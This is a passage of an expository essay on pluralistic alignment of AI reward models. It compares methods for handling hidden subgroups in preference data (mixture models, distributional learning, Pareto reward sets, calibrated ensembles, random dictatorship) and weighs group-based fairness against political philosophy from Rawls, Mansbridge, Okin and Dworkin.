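
The method always returns types, even when the data cannot support them. Suppose there are two equally large types, and the copies predict that they choose x 80% and 30% of the time. A voter who has chosen x once has a 73% probability of belonging to the type that favours x, and a voter who has chosen it twice has an 88% probability. But if every voter in group A answers only once, the method stops after one round, with types that choose x 82% and 33% of the time. Other starting guesses lead to other types that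 fit the votes equally well (own calculation).

The researchers tested it on simulated users with three personality types, who each made a single choice between phrases. Types 1 and 2 were exact opposites, and each made up 30% of users. The table shows how often the best copy for each type correctly predicted that type's choices.

| Training | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
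| Mixture, choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Mixture, choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Using choices among three options improved results for the opposed types, as the theory suggests. The paper reports that this version did best on every measure, but it was less accurate for type 3 than a single model. It also did much worse than models trained with known types, so a pattern that unlimited data would reveal can still be hard to find in practice.

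In another test, simulated users from four countries answered 32 questions each. Average accuracy was 73.5% with the mixture, 73.0% with one model for everyone and 74.0% when the countries were known (own calculation from the paper's figures). More answers per person can't help much when the countries differ so little on the questions asked.

Users whose type is unknown still need one shared model. Chidambaram and colleagues train it to minimise the largest regret of any type, where regret is the reward a type loses by using the shared model instead of its own best model. Because regret is a difference between rewards, adding a constant to a type's reward doesn't affect the result, as it can under the max-min rule. But if one type wants x and the other wants y, minimising the largest regret, like the max-min rule, chooses x and y with equal probability, even if one type is tiny (own calculation).

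Another weakness is that the developer has to choose the number of types, although real preferences probably vary continuously. The result can also depend on the first guess, even when the data are rich.

### A spread of scores for each answer

Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced distributional preference learning, which estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of looking for types of people. The distribution is either a mean and a variance or a set of probabilities for score ranges. A wide distribution suggests that something missing from the model's data affects people's choices. So does a low value on a second measure, the share of the variation in scores that the answers explain. A cautious developer can then rank answers by the low end of their distributions, which penalises an answer that some people strongly dislike.

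The method can provide a warning, but its estimate of the spread may be wrong. If the scores of x and y are independent and normally distributed, a 65% win rate for y shows only that y's mean score exceeds x's by 0.385 times the standard deviation of the difference (own calculation). A small gap with a small spread can therefore produce the same win rate as a large gap with a large spread. To distinguish these cases, the method relies on comparisons with other answers and on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. If each person chooses only once, it also can't distinguish people who firmly disagree with each other from people who waver between the answers.

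Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe another limit in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*. Separate score distributions for each reply don't show whether the same people dislike different replies. Suppose a chatbot gives two replies, and half of the users dislike each one. If the same half dislikes both, those users get no reply they like. If the other half dislikes the second reply, everyone gets one reply they like. The score distributions are identical in both cases.

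### A set of complete rewards

Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues therefore keep a set of complete reward functions, each of which scores every answer. They start with many random candidates and select among them as follows:

1. Shuffle the comparisons.
2. Take the next comparison and drop every candidate that ranks its two answers wrongly, unless that would drop all of them.
3. Continue until one candidate is left or the comparisons run out, and keep a survivor.
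4. Repeat with new shuffles to fill a new set, change its members slightly at random, and start again.

In the running example, the first comparison decides each selection, so about 35% of the selected rewards favour x (own calculation). A minority's comparisons sometimes come first, so rewards that suit the minority can be selected.

The method aims for Pareto-optimal rewards. A reward is Pareto-optimal if no other reward agrees with all the same comparisons and at least one more. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues prove that each hidden group's best policy is Pareto-optimal if nobody makes mistakes.

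The reverse doesn't hold, because a Pareto-optimal reward may not suit any actual group. If ten prompts have two answers each and every answer has at least one supporter, any combination of choices is Pareto-optimal, which gives 1,024 candidates even if the population contains only two groups (own calculation). Mistaken votes cause a similar problem, since a careless click can come first in the shuffle as easily as a considered choice.

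The paper compares this method with distributional preference learning on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. On prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, an ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Averaging the set of rewards reduced this to 17.6%. With distributional learning with score ranges, the rate was 32.1% using average scores and 13.4% using the low end of each distribution. Helpfulness accuracy was 68.2% for the ordinary model and about 66% for the others.

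So both methods can reduce the harm from conflicts in the data. But the hidden factor was the instructions raters received, which the type of prompt often reveals. A subgroup like A2 is harder to find because its members answer the same prompts as everyone else.

### Matching the votes on every pair

If the data can't identify the subgroups, a developer could aim to reproduce the disagreement instead. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) train several reward models and give each a weight. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of answers, the weighted share of models that prefer one answer equals the share of people who do. In the running example, an ensemble of one model that favours x, with a weight of 0.35, and one that favours y, with a weight of 0.65, is pairwise calibrated.

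A small ensemble can be close to perfectly calibrated in general, because the number of models needed for an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε. Halpern and colleagues also prove that a developer can remove models with extreme views with only a limited loss of calibration. Finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble can take an impractical amount of computation, even for a single prompt with known vote shares, so they use a shortcut. They fit one reward model to the vote shares, fit the next to the remaining errors, adjust the weights, and repeat.

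They tested this on four data sets with several ratings per pair. One, MultiPref, had 9,413 pairs with four human annotators each, and on average 63% of the annotators agreed with the majority. On all four, two to four models matched the vote shares on new prompts better than is possible with a single reward that always picks the same answer in a given pair. The improvement levelled off at around six models.

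That comparison is lenient. In the running example, a single reward that always ranks y higher has a squared error of 0.35², or about 0.12, but an ordinary Bradley–Terry model predicts the 65% exactly if one reads its output as a probability (own calculation). The ensemble's advantage is that each of its models gives a definite ranking, which a developer can use to train a language model with a consistent point of view.

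The method needs several people's votes on each pair, but many data sets keep only the majority's choice. It also doesn't reveal people's favourites among three or more answers. In the earlier example, the population is split between the rankings x, y, z and z, y, x. An ensemble with the rankings y, x, z and z, x, y would be calibrated, but half its weight would favour y, which is nobody's first choice (own calculation). Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that avoiding such errors would require rankings or choices among larger sets.

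### Working out which shares are possible

The method in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* calculates an upper limit on the share of people who rank each answer first. These people prefer that answer in every comparison, so their share can't exceed its lowest win rate. The method then gives each answer with probability proportional to its limit.

With only x and y, the limits are 35% and 65%, which are the true shares. Adding z, the answer that made ordinary reward fitting switch to x, doesn't change them. Because z never beats x, its limit is zero, and y still appears 65% of the time (own calculation).

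In the example with the rankings x, y, z and z, y, x, every answer has a limit of 50%, so each appears a third of the time. People whose favourite is x make up half of the population but get it only a third of the time, which is two thirds of their proportional share (own calculation). In general, every group of people with the same favourite gets at least its proportional share divided by the sum of the limits, and the developer can calculate that sum from the data. No method that uses only votes on pairs can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its proportional share, where M is the number of answers, so with ten answers the guarantee cannot exceed a fifth.

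In an experiment using 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional method gave every group at least 48.7% of its proportional share, while ordinary RLHF gave at least one group nothing. But the proportional method's recommendations beat a randomly chosen film in only 59.9% of comparisons, against 77.8% for RLHF. When the researchers used the method to fine-tune a language model to name favourite colours, the worst-served group got only 8.8% of its proportional share, compared with zero under DPO.

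### Choosing a random voter's favourite

The proportional method is meant to imitate a rule that social choice theorists call random dictatorship, which picks a voter at random and gives that voter's favourite answer. On x and y, the rule gives x 35% of the time. Nobody gains by lying about their favourite, because a person's choice matters only when that person is drawn. Votes on pairs don't contain enough information to apply the rule when there are three or more answers, but a developer could ask people for their favourite.

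Random choice gives minorities a share of the outcomes without anyone having to identify them. It treats A1 and A2 alike, and would do the same for a minority spread across every labelled group. But it is a poor substitute for a good compromise, because it ignores everything except first choices. The earlier compromise between the religious and the secular reply gives everyone a utility of 0.6, but a random voter never picks it because it is nobody's favourite. Random choice gives people who want x an average utility of 0.35 and people who want y 0.65. The compromise would give people who want x 0.25 more and people who want y 0.05 less. If it gave everyone a utility above 0.65, both sides would prefer it to random choice (own calculation).

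Choosing at random also becomes less attractive as opinions fragment. If ten equal groups each want a different answer, each gets its favourite a tenth of the time, so even a mediocre compromise may be better for everyone.

A compromise can have a lower average value than the first choice of a randomly drawn voter. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three equal groups. The first values a long summary at 4, a medium one at 1 and a short one at 0. The second has the reverse preferences, and the third values the medium summary at 1 and the others at 0. The medium summary wins most comparisons and the Borda count, but its average value is only 1. Following a random voter's first choice gives an average of 1.22, and always giving a long summary, or always a short one, gives 1.33 (own calculation).

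How often a person asks also matters. Someone who asks for many summaries will get a mixture close to the stated chances, but a grieving person may ask only once. If 1% of voters want a dangerous answer, a strictly proportional rule gives it 1% of the time. Halpern and colleagues don't recommend mirroring the population on highly contested or sensitive questions, where they think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

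They also describe ways of using an ensemble that don't rely on chance. A chatbot could show answers from several models side by side, combine them into one reply, or use the model that best fits a preference the user has stated. In the last case, a member of A2 could ask for a secular reply and get y, even if the developer had never found A2 in the data.

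## Is it fair to represent people through their group?

A developer who has balanced the groups in the training data, and learned what each group wants, might conclude that the model is fair. The reasoning has four steps:

1. A fair aggregate gives each person's preferences due weight.
2. Weighting the groups correctly gives each person's preferences due weight.
3. A group's learned preference stands for the preferences of its members.
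4. The model is therefore fair to the members of each group.

We can test these steps on three kinds of group. The first is united, like B, whose members all want y. The second splits evenly between x and y. The third contains a small subgroup with much at stake: 95% of members want y and gain 1 from getting it, while 5% want x and gain 30. The low-income students in the Pell Grant example were in roughly the position of that 5%.

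The argument works well when a group is united. Any member of B could then speak for the rest, so the only open question is how much weight B should have relative to other groups.

### What due weight means

In the 1950s, the economist John Harsanyi argued for giving everyone's utility equal weight. He imagined someone choosing between two societies with an equal chance of becoming any of the people in the one they chose. A rational person would choose the society with the higher expected utility, which is also the one with the higher average utility. The philosopher John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), but he thought that people who didn't know their place in society would have no basis for assigning such probabilities. They would guard against ending up in the worst position, so he gave priority to the worst-off. Another possible standard is proportional influence,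 under which people who make up 35% of the population get their way 35% of the time.

The table applies these standards to the running example, with one lottery for everyone (own calculation).

| Standard | Chance of x | A1 satisfied | A2 and B satisfied | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average utility | 0% | 0% | 100% | 65% |
| Priority for the worst-off person | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
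| Proportional influence | 35% | 35% | 65% | 54.5% |

Average utility protects A2 and B and leaves A1 with nothing, while the other two standards protect A1 at the expense of A2 and B. The standard in the middle row is based on the worst-off person. A developer who looks for the worst-off labeled group instead can overlook a minority spread across several groups.

In the evenly split group, always giving x, always giving y and tossing a coin all produce the same average utility. In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond argued against Harsanyi that a coin toss is fairer in such cases because it gives everyone a chance of getting what they prefer. Priority for the worst-off and proportional influence both lead to the coin toss.

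The standards' results differ most when some people have more at stake than others. Suppose the group with the small subgroup is the whole population. Always giving x has an average utility of 0.05 × 30, or 1.5, compared with 0.95 for always giving y, so Harsanyi's standard favours the 5%. Proportional influence gives them x only 5% of the time. Priority for the worst-off could give almost any result. If missing the preferred answer leaves everyone at zero, the two sides do equally well when the model gives x 3.2% of the time. If getting the preferred answer leaves everyone at zero, and missing it costs the subgroup 30 and the others 1, they do equally well at 96.8% (own calculation). The preferences are the same in both cases, but missing the preferred answer counts as a forgone benefit in the first and as a harm in the second.

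Rawls avoided this problem by measuring how well off people are by their rights, opportunities, income and wealth. On his view, a student who can't afford college has a claim to priority because she is poor, regardless of how she ranks two chatbot answers. A user who merely dislikes a reply has no such claim, so Rawls's theory offers little direct support for tossing a coin between x and y.

Harsanyi's standard requires knowing how much people care, which their choices between answers don't show. So a developer who counts everyone's vote equally has not given everyone's utility equal weight, and the difference matters most to the small subgroup. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, treats equal weight per person as a value judgment that benefits some people more than others. In its example of an AI assistant for scientists who review papers, a simple majority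 across reviewers favours the largest subfield at the expense of interdisciplinary work.

### Extra weight for a group

If the sampled voters are typical of their groups, correcting the comparison shares gives each person an equal vote. Some political philosophers think this isn't always enough. Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, argues that a state can disempower a national minority without violating any member's civil or political rights. It can encourage outsiders to settle in the minority's region, redraw internal boundaries, or choose the majority's language for public life. A minority with a shared interest in these decisions can be outvoted every time, even though each person's vote counts equally.

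A history of exclusion is another ground for special treatment. In *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, Mansbridge (1999) proposes three criteria for deciding which groups should get help to enter a legislature. A group is a good candidate if the existing process gives it fewer representatives than chance would, its members consider themselves able to represent themselves, and dominant groups have at some time deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so.

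Her proposal aims only to bring a group's share of seats closer to its share of the population. For a preference model, that would support raising B's weight from 10% to 40% when B supplies too few comparisons, but no higher. In *Exclusion by Design*, Clayton, O'Brien and Piscopo ask how the case changes when people in power work against including a group. Mansbridge (2023), in *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited*, accepts that her original analysis didn't sufficiently stress situations in which only power can counteract power.

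Giving a group extra weight, for whatever reason, helps its members only if they want the same thing. In an evenly split group, the votes cancel at any weight. In the group with the small subgroup, support for y exceeds support for x by 90 points, so doubling the group's weight doubles the margin counted against the people with the most to lose.

In the running example, suppose A is the group with a history of exclusion and gets enough extra weight for x to win the pooled vote. The extra weight also applies to the votes of A2, whose members may have suffered the same exclusion as A1's. But A2's members go from always getting the answer they want to never getting it.

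The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a similar objection to special rights for cultural minorities. In *Feminism and Multiculturalism* (1998), she argues that defenders of these rights pay too little attention to differences among a group's members, especially between men and women. In *Susan Okin Responds*, a reply to her critics, she adds that cultural group rights often reinforce existing hierarchies, whereas special rights for women don't let powerful women control less powerful ones.

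Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression, and the State*, replies that this depends on the kind of right. Autonomy over marriage and divorce gives a group direct power over its members, but extra representation in a political body does not. Extra weight in a preference model is more like extra representation, since nobody has to follow a chatbot's advice. Giving A its own answers is a little closer to autonomy, because A's majority then decides which reply members of A2 get by default. But they can ask for a different reply much more easily than they could escape a group's marriage law. Okin's objection therefore has less force against a chatbot, though any harm still falls on A2.

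This debate doesn't apply to many labels. Contemporary theories of multiculturalism mainly concern groups defined by ethnicity, nationality or religion, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. People aged 45 to 54, for example, share no history of exclusion and have few distinctive interests, so a developer would need some other reason to give them extra weight.

### Minorities within a group

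Even with the right weights, the argument works only if a group's learned preference represents its members. Green (1994), in *Internal Minorities and their Rights*, drew attention to minorities within minority groups, who may need protection from their own group as well as from the wider society. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, lists women, children, LGBTQ+ people, members of lower castes and people on low incomes as possible examples. Their common feature is a lack of power. Women make up about half of most cultural groups, so even an evenly split group can contain an internal minority. A2, however, may be outnumbered without being oppressed.

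Okin describes several ways a group's official view can misrepresent such people. Self-appointed leaders tend to be men. Much of the inequality occurs at home, where outsiders don't see it. Older women may accept the rules they grew up with and help enforce them. Okin therefore wants young women in particular to take part in any negotiation about group rights. She cites Laurie Olsen's study of a Californian high school, where daughters of immigrants faced much stronger pressure than sons to maintain their parents' culture.

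Spinner-Halev draws a different lesson from the same study. Almost all of these young women said they would be less strict with their own daughters, and he takes this as evidence that living in a liberal society changes immigrant groups within a generation or two. If he is right, a group preference learned from today's comparisons could soon be out of date, especially for younger members.

Defenders of group rights also question who gets to decide that a group's stated view isn't what its members really think. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, calls it patronising to assume that women who reject feminism are victims of indoctrination. He concedes that they often are, and wants a middle way between uncritically accepting people's view of themselves and uncritically imposing an outsider's. Herr, in *A Third World Feminist Defense of Multiculturalism*, discusses women who vehemently defend their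 own non-liberal cultures against outside criticism. A preference model accepts people's choices uncritically, but a developer who overruled those choices by claiming that members of A don't know their own minds would make the opposite mistake of imposing an outsider's view.

Spinner-Halev adds that it matters who imposes the change. He argues that when a state oppresses a group, not forcing reform on that group is often more important than preventing discrimination against women within it. One of his examples is a mostly Jewish legislature changing the family law of Israeli Muslims. A developer has much less power than a state, but a company whose staff all come from B should hesitate before deciding which members of A are authentic.

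In the running example, A2 agrees with B, so the developer may be tempted to consult only members of A2. Everyone would then appear to want y, and A1 would lose its say. Schraub, in *The Distinctive Political Status of Dissident Minorities*, discusses members of marginalised groups who dissent from their group's consensus on matters the group sees as critical. People from the majority can use such a dissenter as a token, citing that person's opinion as proof that they have engaged with the whole group. It is therefore a mistake to let either A1 or A2 speak for the other.

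Some philosophers answer worries about internal minorities by pointing out that members can leave. Zucker cites another work by Green, *Rights of Exit*, as an influential critique of this answer. People who leave a religion or a culture can lose their family and friends. Removing a label from a chatbot's settings is much easier, and it works for A2, because a user who doesn't state a label could get y, the answer that suits the population as a whole. Removing the label would not help someone whose preference loses both within the group and in the whole population.

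Halley, in *Culture Constrains*, thinks that Okin and Kymlicka disagree less about philosophy than about how common and serious these conflicts are. Disagreement about group labels in preference models may be similar. Everyone can agree that a united group's average represents its members and that an evenly split group's does not, so whether group labels are fair depends largely on how often real groups resemble each case. Evidence from annotators and surveys suggests that firmly united groups are uncommon.

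### Shared experience without shared opinions

In political theory, descriptive representation means that representatives resemble the people they represent, as when women represent women. Anne Phillips, one of its main defenders, argued in the 1990s that it matters who is present when decisions are made, as well as which ideas they bring. Mansbridge's case for descriptive representation counts against treating a group's learned preference as representing its members, although the general idea might seem to support doing so.

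She distinguishes two functions of a legislature, aggregation and deliberation. When a legislature aggregates, it settles conflicts of interest by counting votes, and each interest should have power in proportion to the number of people who hold it. For this purpose it doesn't matter who casts the votes, so a right-handed politician can represent left-handed voters perfectly well if they would vote out a politician who ignored them. When a legislature deliberates, it tries to understand a problem, and people who have lived with the problem often notice things that others miss.

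Although deliberation in theory needs only one person per perspective, Mansbridge thinks a disadvantaged group often needs several representatives in practice, mainly because its members disagree. In her example, one Black member of the US Congress declined to support the Congressional Black Caucus's alternative budget, and another condemned the State Department for refusing Yasir Arafat a visa. She argues that Congress represented African Americans better with both men than it would have with only one.

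In the running example, a random assembly of 100 people would contain about 60 from A, of whom about 35 would want x and 25 would want y. Their disagreement would be visible in the debate and in the vote. A single delegate for A would have to choose a side or describe a compromise. A group's learned preference is like this delegate, and Mansbridge's argument favours having the 60 members in the assembly over having one delegate.

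She also warns of essentialism, the assumption that all members of a group share some essential trait. It can lead people to treat the interests of a group's dominant members as those of its weaker members too, without noticing. Her example is feminist organisations that appealed to sisterhood but mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women.

Iris Marion Young offered a way to value shared experience without this assumption. People in a similar social position may share a perspective, meaning that they have had similar experiences and tend to ask similar questions, while holding different opinions about the answers. Low-income students may all have worried about tuition fees and still disagree about whether a chatbot should bring up financial aid unprompted. If a group is evenly split, the developer can't tell from the average which answer to give, but the group's members may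 still know what a good answer has to take into account.

Mansbridge thinks descriptive representation is especially useful for what she calls uncrystallized interests, on which people have not yet formed clear positions. In 2023 she gave the example of Black maternal health, a cause that Black women in Congress took up through a caucus of their own. A data set of comparisons can easily miss such interests, because voters can only choose between answers that already exist. If neither x nor y addresses what people in A most need, no weighting of their votes will reveal that need. A developer could learn more by asking them to write or criticise answers.

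For some prompts, a single reply could then present several views. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, call this aim Overton pluralism and distinguish it from reproducing how common each view is. Covering the range of views resembles Mansbridge's deliberation, and matching their frequency resembles her aggregation. Of the 29 works that met their survey's criteria, only four concerned the range of views, and all four considered it across a whole population rather than within a country or demographic group.

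A defender of the four-step argument could reply that fairness requires only a fair vote, and that members of A2 had one and lost to A1, as people in democracies often do. But Mansbridge thinks that proportional representation is legitimate only with strong protection for minority rights, and with either power-sharing or interests that cut across groups, so that people who lose on one issue can find allies on another. A policy that decides each group's answer separately prevents members of A2 from finding allies in B.

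### Preferences about other people's answers

So far, each voter has cared only about the answer they receive. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin called such preferences personal and contrasted them with external preferences, which concern what other people should get. In *Taking Rights Seriously* (1977), he argued that a utilitarian who counts external preferences fails to treat people as equals. If non-swimmers vote for a swimming pool because they admire swimmers, the swimmers benefit from other people's votes as well as their own. Dworkin worried more about prejudice, which can make people's interests count for less because others think less of them.

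External preferences could decide the result in group A, and the data wouldn't show it. Suppose that 25% of the population are members of A who want x for themselves, and another 25% are members who want y for themselves. The remaining members of A, 10% of the population, don't mind which reply they get but think everyone in A ought to hear x, the one that draws on religious faith. If they vote accordingly, 58.3% of A chooses x, as in the running example. If only personal preferences count, A is evenly split (own calculation).

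Dworkin would say that the people who want x for themselves are counted twice, because other voters support them. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher, replied that nobody counts twice in such a vote, because each person has one vote. He argued that ignoring the votes of people who vote out of concern for others would mean not counting those people at all.

Hart has a point about the arithmetic, but it doesn't settle whether those votes should decide which reply A2 gets. Members of A2 are affected by the reply they get, while the 10% lose nothing if someone else gets a secular one. That seems a good reason to let each person's preference decide when the model can give different people different answers.

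The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that even this modest principle of respecting personal choice can conflict with a unanimous preference. Suppose two people have one copy of a risqué book. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the other man enjoy it. The other man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread. If each decides whether he himself reads it, the prude doesn't and the other man does, yet both would have preferred the prude to read it instead. This conflict can arise when people have preferences about each other's personal choices, which *Whose?* calls "nosy" preferences.

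Excluding every external preference would also discard votes cast out of concern for others. In the Pell Grant example, 80% of users have high incomes and don't want the information for themselves. If more than three eighths of them voted to include it for the sake of low-income students, inclusion would win a majority (own calculation). Without those votes, the low-income students, who have the most at stake, would be outvoted.

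It therefore makes sense to treat external preferences differently depending on whether they come from a view about what others need or a wish to control how others live. A single comparison can't show which motive a voter has, or even whether the preference is external. A developer could at least ask voters which reply they would want for themselves and, separately, which reply the chatbot should give to people in general.

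### The moral costs of finer labels

If a label hides opposed subgroups, a more detailed label may separate them. But using more detailed labels requires data and has drawbacks for the people being labeled.

One drawback of finer labels is that the information that helps the developer serve people better also reduces their privacy. In an earlier example, a new label that put most of A1 in one half of A and most of A2 in the other raised the share of satisfied people from 75% to 85%. Someone who knows only that a user belongs to A can guess whether that user wants x or y with 58.3% accuracy. With the finer label, accuracy rises to 75% (own calculation). If x is the reply that draws on faith, this is close to guessing the user's religion, and anyone with access to the records can do it.

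A United Nations training text, UNSSC's *Diversity within Minority Groups*, points out that people have a right not to identify with a minority group, so that they can avoid discrimination. A chatbot that serves people well only if they state a label puts those who use that right at a disadvantage. In the running example, this affects A1, whose members get x if they reveal their label and y if they don't.

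Finer labels can also strengthen stereotypes. In the half of A that contains most of A1, people who want x outnumber people who want y by five to one, compared with 1.4 to one in A as a whole (own calculation). Members of A2 in that half get x under either label, but the finer label makes them look much more likely to want it. Wu and Bodhwani warn that very small groups encourage unsupported assumptions about their members.

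There is also no natural point at which to stop dividing groups into smaller ones. Okin wanted to hear from a group's women, particularly young women, as well as its leaders. But she also observed that young Muslim women in France disagreed about headscarves, which some saw as a positive statement of identity and others as an imposition. Parekh notes that in some societies women have low status when young and great authority as grandmothers, so that "woman" is itself too simple a category.

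Wu and Bodhwani think labels are best used to define a population and check how well a model serves each part of it, and that nobody should treat them as evidence that a group has a standard viewpoint. This check can catch errors that cancel out across groups. It would miss A2, but it needs labels only from a sample of volunteers, while a policy that varies by label needs one from every user it is meant to help.

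Mansbridge's answer to critics of descriptive representation also helps decide which labels are worth recording. The critics asked why a legislature should represent women or Black people but not redheads or left-handed people. She replied that left-handed people should have a say when their perspective is relevant, for example in the design of surgical instruments, or when their interests conflict with other people's. Religion passes this test for a prompt about grief but handedness does not, and neither passes for a request to fix a spreadsheet formula.
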